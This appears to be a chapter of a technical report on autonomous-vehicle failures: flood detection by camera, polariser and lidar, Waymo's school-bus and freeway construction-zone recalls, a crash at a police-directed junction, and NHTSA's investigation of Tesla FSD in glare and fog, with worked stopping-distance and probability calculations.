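A car travelling at speed *v* covers *vt* during a delay of *t* seconds, and then needs *v*² / 2*a* to stop if it brakes at a rate *a*. Take 40 mph, the speed limit on the flooded San Antonio road, which is 17.9 metres per second. With a delay of one second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the distance is

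17.9 × 1 + 17.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 18 + 53 = 71 metres.

The earlier figure of 49 metres for the same speed was based on half the delay and harder braking. A cautious system should plan for the longer distance, since the road's grip near the water is unknown.

If the car first detects the flood at 35 metres, it travels 18 metres before the brakes act and has 17 left to slow down, so it enters the water at about 33 mph. If it detects the flood at 10 metres, it enters at the full 40 mph. To stop within 35 metres, it would have to be driving at no more than about 26 mph. Slowing down in heavy rain, before there is any sign of a flood, therefore partly makes up for weak detection.

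### Polarised cameras

Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Water polarises the daylight it reflects much more than dry tarmac does. Nguyen and colleagues put a horizontal polarising filter over one lens of a stereo camera and a vertical one over the other, so water tends to look different in the two images.

On a country road, their system found 86% of the water pixels, but only 38% of the pixels it marked were labelled as water. In a car park beside roadworks, the figures were 84% and 22%. Many of the false alarms were wet ground, which also polarises light. These results correspond to an IoU of roughly 36% and 21%. The first is higher than most FRED scores and the second is near the middle, but the comparison is only approximate because the datasets differ and these training and test images came from the same drives, which makes the task easier.

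Detection again got worse with distance. The paper reports detections beyond 100 metres, but the share of water the system found fell from about 90% within 10 metres to as little as 20% at around 35 metres.

*A Multimodal Vision Sensor for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a simpler rule, in which the software labels a road pixel as water if at least 60% of its light is polarised. Judging by the reflection equations, this works mainly at short range. With unpolarised daylight and a camera 1.77 metres above the road, the surface reflection drops below 60% polarisation at a little over 5 metres. Skylight is often already polarised, which can strengthen or reverse the effect.

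The sun's position also affects detection. The thesis *Ground surface classification by stereo polarised image sensors* tested a dedicated polarisation sensor in city streets and found that detection worked well when the camera faced away from the sun. It also tried to measure the distance to the water with two cameras, but this failed because the road surface had too few features to match between the images.

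Polarisation sensors also cost more and need careful calibration. In *PolarVis*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to generate polarisation images from ordinary photographs. A vehicle detector had an accuracy score of 86.3% with the generated images, compared with 87.0% with real measurements. But they did not test the method on flooded roads. The network infers polarisation from the photograph alone, so if water looks like dry tarmac in the photograph, there is no polarisation measurement to show the difference.

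### Lidar gaps and maps of the dry road

A car with a map of the dry road could use missing lidar returns as evidence of standing water. It would work out its position, look up where the road surface should be, and check which pulses fail to return from there. If it could also measure the height of the water surface, it could subtract the mapped height of the road to get the depth.

*HydroMap* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stereo cameras on boats to measure the height of the water surface in canals, where lidar returns were sparse or missing. The error was below 5 cm in three test areas. A car could estimate water depth by subtracting the road's mapped height from the height of the water surface. If the map had an independent error of 5 cm, the depth error would be about 7 cm. Nobody has yet shown that the method works from a car in a storm, where spray and waves make the surface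 harder to measure.

FRED was designed to support this research and includes an experimental tool that fills in missing lidar points at road level. But Malone and colleagues published results only for camera methods, so there is no score yet for combining camera and lidar data.

Range would also be a limit here. The manufacturer of FRED's lidar specifies a detection rate above 90% at up to 45 metres for a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light. At 71 metres, the lidar may get no return from dry tarmac either, so a gap there is weak evidence of water, though longer-range sensors would help. A map also shows the road as it was before the flood, and the water may since have washed part of it away.

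### Estimating depth from pictures

Most image-based methods look for a partly submerged object and estimate the water's depth from the object's known size. Fuad and Qian review several of these methods, including one that used stop signs and had an average error of about 12 cm. FloodVision, which combines a general vision-language model with a list of typical object sizes, reduced this to 8.17 cm.

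Even an average error of 8.17 cm is large for a car that has to decide whether to drive on. If the true depth is normally distributed around the estimate, that error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 cm. If the car must avoid water deeper than 30 cm and keep the chance of meeting it below 0.5%, the lower of the two stopping thresholds worked out earlier, it could drive on only when it estimated the depth at less than about 4 cm. With the 4.8% threshold, the limit would be about 13 cm.

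Fuad and Qian claim much better precision for their model, FloodLlama. They took an open vision-language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on computer-generated street scenes with water from 0 to 40 cm deep. On other generated scenes, they report an average error of 0.40 cm overall and 0.97 cm for water deeper than 30 cm. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 0.796 cm for what appears to be the same version of the model. They also give an error of under 0.80 cm for a smaller version, but they projected that figure from unfinished training.

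The test on real photographs was much coarser. The model classified 3,034 cropped images of vehicles as showing no flooding, water up to about 30 cm deep, or deeper water. It got 98.62% right, compared with 86.61% for an earlier system. The 30 cm boundary is useful for drivers, but a model can score well on this test with errors of many centimetres, so the result does not confirm the sub-centimetre accuracy.

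In the deepest generated scenes, FloodLlama underestimated the depth more often than it overestimated it, which is the more dangerous mistake. Its training scenes go no deeper than 40 cm, around the depth at which an electric SUV floats. FloodLlama was designed to map floods from TikTok videos, and it needs more computing power than cars usually carry. It also needs another vehicle in view, standing in the water, so it can't reliably judge the depth on an empty road.

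## Waymo and the stopped school bus

A stopped school bus is much easier to detect than floodwater because it is large and yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for one, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and Texas law also requires them to stay stopped while the signals are on. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer that the company's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. Yet in the 2025/26 school year, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in Austin alone.

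### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus. It then drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That may explain why the car set off, but it doesn't explain as easily why the car kept going once it was in front of the bus.

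NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on this one media report. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and concluded that earlier incidents were likely.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review footage from its bus cameras, which record cars passing the stop arm. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November.

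The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. In the letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they said five of the violations had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

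Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall on 10 December.

The five violations after 5 November are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear in the letter. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, so those cars may still have been running the old version. The district had good reason to feel misled, but violations after 17 November are a better test of the fix.

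### How one goal overrode the rule

The recall covers 3,067 units of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the fault in more detail than it later did for flooded roads. It had designed the system to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, a class that includes public buses and school buses. This is a sensible goal, since a car that blocks a bus can delay dozens of people. At a stopped school bus, however, it could lead to a violation:

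1. The car approaches the bus and slows down or stops, as the law requires.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other vehicles are about to do.
3. The system concludes that it may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drives on to get out of the way, while the bus's lights are still flashing or its stop arm is still out.

Waymo's features for priority vehicles predated the fault. The company wrote that the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users.

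New predictions alone can cause a car to break a rule. Suppose the system estimates the chance, *q*, that it is blocking a priority vehicle, and assigns a penalty of 20 × *q* to staying put and 10 to driving past the bus. The car then passes the bus whenever *q* is above 0.5. If the old software estimates *q* at 0.1, the penalty for staying is 2 and the car waits. If the new software estimates *q* at 0.6, the penalty for staying is 12 and the car passes the bus. The penalty of 10 for passing was too low in both cases, but the old software's lower estimate of *q* kept the car from moving.

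These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published its method. In this example, engineers could either correct the predictions or rank the rule above the goal so that no prediction can outweigh it. Waymo's remedy sounds like the second, since the company says the updated system no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The fault was also easy to miss, because the car stops at first and so appears to follow the law. The faulty system passes if a test checks only whether the car stops, or if the bus switches off its lights after a few seconds. The violation comes later, and only if the system classifies the car as being in the way.

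Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. That car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule.

### Whether the system learned a proxy

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If he is right, this would be a good example of a proxy. A network might learn to stop and then continue when the way is clear. That rule is correct at a stop sign and often looks correct at a school bus. Experiments described later in this report show that trained networks can learn such rules.

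The filing is more consistent with a conflict between goals than with a car that had learned to treat buses as stop signs. Waymo described features it had deliberately designed, the fault appeared with a particular release, and the remedy changed which goal comes first. A car that treated buses as stop signs would be expected to drive on whenever the way looked clear, whether or not it was blocking anything.

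Learning may still have played a part, because prediction software is usually a trained network, and a learned error about what the bus would do next could have caused the conflict. Waymo also wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", but this could describe a choice made by either a trained network or hand-written code.

The conflict does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven remain unexplained. Some may have happened before the new release reached the fleet. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* also reported on videos of some cars not stopping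 for the bus at all. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, but Waymo has not said so.

### Violations after the remedy

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses in Austin after the whole fleet had the new software:

- On 1 December, a car passed a bus that was picking up students. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.
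- On 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.
- On 12 and 14 January 2026, cars passed two more buses, the second of them on a special-needs route.
- On 25 March, a car passed a bus that was loading children, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported.

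The district's total stood at 24 in mid-January, according to School Transportation News, although Blad gave 23 at the end of the month.

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said that his staff did everything Waymo asked, but that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", so it seems to have been working on how well its cars recognise the buses' signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall. Waymo has not published the results.

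The session could not have resolved much, because a car park lacks the traffic that affects a car's predictions on a real street. Four hours with seven buses can still produce useful images of different lights. Violations soon afterwards don't show that the data was useless, because Waymo needed time to use it in its software and test the result.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened an investigation into the Austin violations on 23 January. It published its first findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

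At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

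This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car stopped and waited, but the system apparently could not determine whether the signals were on, and a remote worker wrongly told it they were off. The recall remedy could not help, because a rule to stay stopped for flashing lights has no effect once the system treats the lights as off. Waymo says its cars may reject remote advice, but this one followed it.

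The other drivers may also have contributed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the cars that passed the bus prompted the Waymo's question, although the NTSB's own account gives only the order of events. Seeing other cars get through a flooded road is useful evidence that the water is shallow, but the drivers who passed the bus were breaking the law.

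NHTSA had asked about this possibility six weeks earlier. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how the driving system or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how often each car had encountered one, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy had worked. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. The query, which replaced the October 2025 investigation, can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

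The size of that majority is unknown because NHTSA kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The notice lists only eight citations from Austin. News reports in November, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), still gave year-old figures of 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta.

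The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the remedy and the query. Most of the violations could therefore have occurred after the remedy even if they had become much less frequent.

The drop in violations in Austin fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement" but is too small to establish it. The cameras recorded 19 violations in about twelve and a half weeks up to 14 November, or 1.5 a week, and about five more in the eight weeks between 17 November and mid-January. If three of those eight weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight violations in the other five. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be a nearly one in five chance of seeing five or fewer.

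Waymo responded to the recall query by saying it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that account is complete, it is much better evidence of progress, even though the period includes the summer holidays. But a citation usually requires a camera or a witness. Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the first 19 violations, so in a district without cameras, a car could pass a bus and leave no official record.

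### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo said it believed the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but Waymo did not include those rates in the recall report.

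Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's cameras, on 519 buses, record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers. In a school year of about 175 days, that is about one violation per bus every 13 school days. A fair comparison with Waymo also requires the number of times its cars and human drivers encounter stopped buses.

Suppose Waymo's cars meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week nationwide. The 1.5 weekly violations in Austin would then amount to one in about 1,300 encounters, and violations in other cities would raise that rate. Human drivers in Austin would also commit one violation per 1,300 encounters if each bus meets 100 cars a day while its lights are flashing, but their rate would be five times as high, or one in 260, if each bus meets only 20. Without the actual numbers of encounters, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's claim is true.

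About 98% of drivers who receive a citation in Austin do not receive another, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo received more than 20 citations. Its fleet drives far more than any one person, so the comparison is unfair in one way. But the cars share their software, so a successful fix after the first citation should have prevented the rest.

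Waymo also reported that the fault behind the recall caused no collisions, but 24 violations are too few to establish that the risk is low. Even with no collisions among them, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's claim of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians covers all its driving, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are around school buses.

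Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, asks when a company should stop operating if its software is known to be breaking traffic law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. The Austin district's request would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, so it would have restricted service much more than avoiding a few roads in a storm. But it would have protected children while Waymo worked out why its cars were still passing stopped buses.

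## Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Road crews and police officers can change the rules on an ordinary road for a few hours at a time, unlike the flashing lights on a school bus, which always mean the same thing and can be covered by one rule. Cones can close a lane that is smooth, dry and empty, and an officer's raised hand overrides a green light. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls because its cars had mishandled such situations. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars.

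Waymo expected freeways to be difficult. When it opened freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there. About a year later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of problems with construction and police activity.

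### Thirteen entries in the spring

The first known cases happened in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo wrote in the recall report that NHTSA published that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have blocked the ramps on its maps before any car got there.

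Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working.

Traffic cones mark a lane as closed but don't physically block it. Along a closed lane on a fast US road, they are often about 100 feet apart, which is enough room for six of Waymo's Jaguars end to end. Software that looks only for obstacles will detect two small objects with a gap between them and an empty lane beyond. To stay out of the lane, the software has to treat the separate cones as one line.

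Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". Police chased it until it left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. CBS News did not establish whether his car was one of the seven in the filing, but his account fits Waymo's description of the defect, in which a car may enter a construction zone and drive "at speed".

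Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the ones that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

### How the two causes interact

Waymo blamed the entries on "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both. It did not name the other hazards, which could include a car braking hard ahead, debris, or traffic merging into fewer lanes. Moving into an empty lane would normally be a good response to these.

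A small model shows how the two causes can combine, though Waymo's actual method is not public. Let *r* be the system's estimate of the chance that the neighbouring lane is closed, *K* the penalty for entering a closed lane, and *H* the penalty for staying put and facing the hazard. The car changes lane when

*r* × *K* < *H*, or *r* < *H* / *K*.

In this example, *K* is 100. If the hazard is moderate, with *H* at 30, and the system barely recognises the closure, with *r* at 0.1, the penalty is 10 for entering and 30 for staying. The car enters, mainly because the system failed to recognise the closure. If the system recognises the closure fairly well, with *r* at 0.6, but rates the hazard at 70, the penalty is 60 for entering and 70 for staying. The car enters again, this time because its priorities are wrong.

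Engineers could prevent both entries by raising *K* to 1,000, since the car would then enter only if *r* was below 0.03 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. But if an unusual closure leads the system to put *r* at 0.01, the car still enters in both cases. The penalty's effect is proportional to *r*, so if the system doesn't recognise the closure at all and puts *r* at zero, the car enters however high *K* is.

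A very high penalty also causes mistakes in other situations. If the system puts *r* at 0.05 for an open lane, perhaps because a truck is carrying cones, the car will stay behind the moderate hazard when it should move over. In rare cases, a car should even enter a closed lane, for example to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle when the closed lane is clearly empty. Waymo may have written "inappropriately" because avoiding other hazards is a proper goal, but the system gave it too much weight.

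### The June remedy

The first version of the recall report on NHTSA's site, dated 17 June, promised better software without describing it in any detail. The amended version of 2 July lists the changes:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- a higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone
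- a better response to emergency vehicles in such a zone
- better advance information about planned closures, and more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered one.

The first two address the two causes directly, and better information about planned closures helps keep cars away from them. The lower speed, the better response to emergency vehicles and the remote assistance reduce the harm if a car enters one anyway. On a dry road, with half a second's delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 28 metres from 35 mph. Slowing down also does less harm than refusing to use a lane, so the software can do it on weaker evidence. But a car that detects no sign of a closure will still continue at full speed.

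Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and started driving on freeways again on 25 June. By 29 June every car that could drive without a human had the update. Waymo began offering passengers freeway routes again on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the new recall filing. As with the school buses, the violations continued after a remedy.

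| Period in 2026 | Known incidents | What Waymo had already done |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Nothing specific to closures that it has disclosed |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restrictions and operational changes after Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | June software remedy on every driverless car |
| 9 November | 3 | The same remedy |

The totals for spring and autumn are similar, at 13 in 38 days and 11 in 40, but the June remedy may still have had an effect. Both periods start and end with an incident or a count that Waymo chose to report, and the number of freeway miles and closures in each is not public. The rate per closure fell by more than 80% if Waymo's cars passed five times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, but rose by about 70% if they passed only half as many.

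Waymo told Reuters that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 20 November the company was still working on a remedy, and it kept its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. The new recall, 26E086, also covers sixth-generation systems, which the June recall did not.

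Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, and its June filing mentions none in the spring incidents. As with the school buses, about two dozen incidents without a known crash are too few to show that the risk is low. A crash in a construction zone may also injure people on foot, who rely on the cones to keep traffic out.

### Why a fix may miss the next closure

The 13 spring entries happened on only three days. If several cars entered the same zone on the same day, Waymo may have learned about as few as three or four layouts. Closures differ in their signs, cone spacing, lighting, truck positions, road shape and other features. If there are eight such features, each with four common forms, they can combine in 65,536 (4⁸) ways.

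A trained network doesn't need an example of every combination, and most are probably easy once it has learned what cones usually mean. But an update can pass every test based on known cases and still fail on a combination the tests left out. If the fleet passed 500 different closures a week, an update that handled 99% of them would still fail at five.

Several cars can also enter the same closure, because they all run the same software. Five did so on 19 April and seven on 18 May. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three more entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another three incidents followed on 9 November. If the Burlingame cars are among the eight in the recall, these four days account for 18 of the 24 known incidents.

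This suggests a partial defence that doesn't require better recognition: immediately closing a stretch of road to the rest of the fleet when one car enters a zone there. With this defence, only four of those 18 incidents would have happened if each day's cars had reached the same zone one after another. It would fail if the cars arrived within seconds of each other or entered different zones. Waymo has not published how quickly one car's entry changes the routes of the others.

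### California's ban and the traffic break

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, for passenger service and for testing. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, it said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over entries in May.

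To end the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not said publicly how many closures a car must handle correctly, or whether those closures must differ from the ones Waymo's engineers used to develop the fix. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

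The department's second reason for the ban was an incident on 6 November, when California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break without cones on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that someone could clear debris. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes and holds everyone behind it, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A Waymo tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, and officers steered their cars into its path. The Waymo then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

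Every object in that scene was ordinary. The road beyond the patrol cars was open and probably empty, and overtaking a slow vehicle is normal freeway driving. Only the officers' driving indicated the closure. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, but at his first one he worked out that he should stay behind the police.

He also argues that the Waymo would probably not have hit anything if it had got past, because such cars are good at avoiding obstacles. That may be true of debris in plain view, but workers in a closed lane may step out without looking because they believe no traffic is coming. The officers also had to use their own cars as a barrier.

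### The officer who disappeared from view

The other November recall, 26E087, concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

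NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Austin that probably describes the same collision. The public version omits the day in May, so the match is not certain. At 10:01 a.m., a Waymo Jaguar with nobody in the driver's seat approached a junction where officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the crossing traffic to clear and moved off. An officer had directed another car into the junction from the Waymo's right. The Waymo slowed to give way, but the two cars collided, with the Waymo's speed reported as 8 mph. Tow trucks removed both cars, and Waymo reported no injuries.

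In this report, Waymo did not mention an instruction to stop or a blocked view, so a reader could conclude that the car had just misjudged a gap. As with the San Antonio flood, the recall filing described the fault more clearly than the company's first account did.

Waymo also said in the crash report that the car was within its operating limits. That makes sense, because officers can take over a junction at any time after a crash or a power cut, and a company cannot mark those junctions on a map in advance.

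The Austin car obeyed the first signal, which suggests that it had recognised the officer. In Los Angeles in January, another Waymo slowed at a green light for an officer standing partly in the road, according to a second crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. That car was also in a collision, with an SUV, but it was right to slow down. Waymo's cars could therefore respond to a visible officer despite a green light, at least sometimes, and the error in Austin came after the officer disappeared from view.

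### Retaining an instruction

Better cameras would not have solved this problem, because the information the car needed was no longer in the scene. Let *oₜ* be everything the sensors pick up at time *t*. A system with no memory chooses its action from that alone:

*aₜ* = *f*(*oₜ*).

A car should go at a clear junction with no officer, but wait at one where an officer told it to stop ten seconds ago and is now hidden behind a van. If the sensor readings are the same at both junctions, *f* gives the same action for both, so the system must get one of them wrong. Clear junctions without an officer are far more common in recorded driving, so training will favour going.

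To get both right, the system has to carry something forward. Call this stored state *mₜ*. At each moment the system updates it from the previous state and the new input, and then uses it to choose the action:

*mₜ* = *g*(*mₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*), and *aₜ* = *f*(*oₜ*, *mₜ*).

When the officer signals the car to stop, *g* sets the state to "stop". *g* should keep that state while the officer is hidden, and clear it only when the officer waves the car on or something else shows that the instruction has ended.

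Waymo's system must already retain some history, because it predicts how other road users will move. Tracking software can estimate where a hidden pedestrian is for a few seconds. But a system can store an officer's position without storing the officer's order, and it could stop following the order for several reasons. It might delete the order along with the officer's track, keep only a short stretch of past input, or retain the order but give more weight to the clear junction. The published accounts of the recall fit all three explanations.

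The difficult part is deciding when a stored instruction ends. If the car waits for an explicit release and the officer has gone home, it will block the junction indefinitely. Suppose that officers hold a lane for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to end the hold at any moment. If the car has seen nothing of the officer for *τ* seconds, the chance that the instruction still applies is

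*e*^(−*τ*/30).

The chance that the officer's order still applies is about 85% after 5 seconds and 37% after 30 seconds. If driving against the order is 50 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait until that chance falls below 1/51, or about 2%. That takes almost two minutes, which is a long time to hold up the drivers behind.

New evidence could shorten the wait. The car might edge forward until the officer is visible again, or watch whether traffic beside it starts to move. A gap in the crossing traffic is weak evidence, because the officer may be about to release the car or another group of vehicles may be about to come through. The car could also request remote assistance, but staff would need to see the earlier signal as well, because the current camera image alone would be just as ambiguous to them.

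Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It filed the recall two weeks later. According to AutoSpies, the timing was partly due to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. Waymo has not published how long the updated software continues to follow an order to stop, or what it treats as permission to go.

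## Whether a car can tell that conditions are unfamiliar

The Waymo in Austin detected the officer's order before its view was blocked, but in fog or low sun, a camera may never pick up what the car needs to respond to. A washed-out image of a busy road can look much like an image of an empty road. A car that detects that its view has become unreliable can still cope by slowing down or alerting a person to take over. Since 2024, US regulators have been examining whether Tesla's cars do this.

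### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system that can steer, brake and follow a route under the driver's supervision. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, and one report alleged an injury, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

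By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA's opening document for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles were affected, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage, which covered fewer model years. It also listed six more recent incidents that might be related.

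The investigation covers both how well the cameras work in fog and whether the car can detect that their view is impaired. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

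Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which suggests the other six would have happened anyway. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher than nine. A crash rate can't be calculated from this count, because the number of miles FSD drives in fog or glare is not public.

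Tesla has made a much stronger claim in public. In the document that closed the first stage, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The term apparently means that the network uses the raw sensor readings, before the usual image processing. This could preserve detail in very bright areas, but it can't restore detail where the sensor is saturated or show a car behind a cloud of dust.

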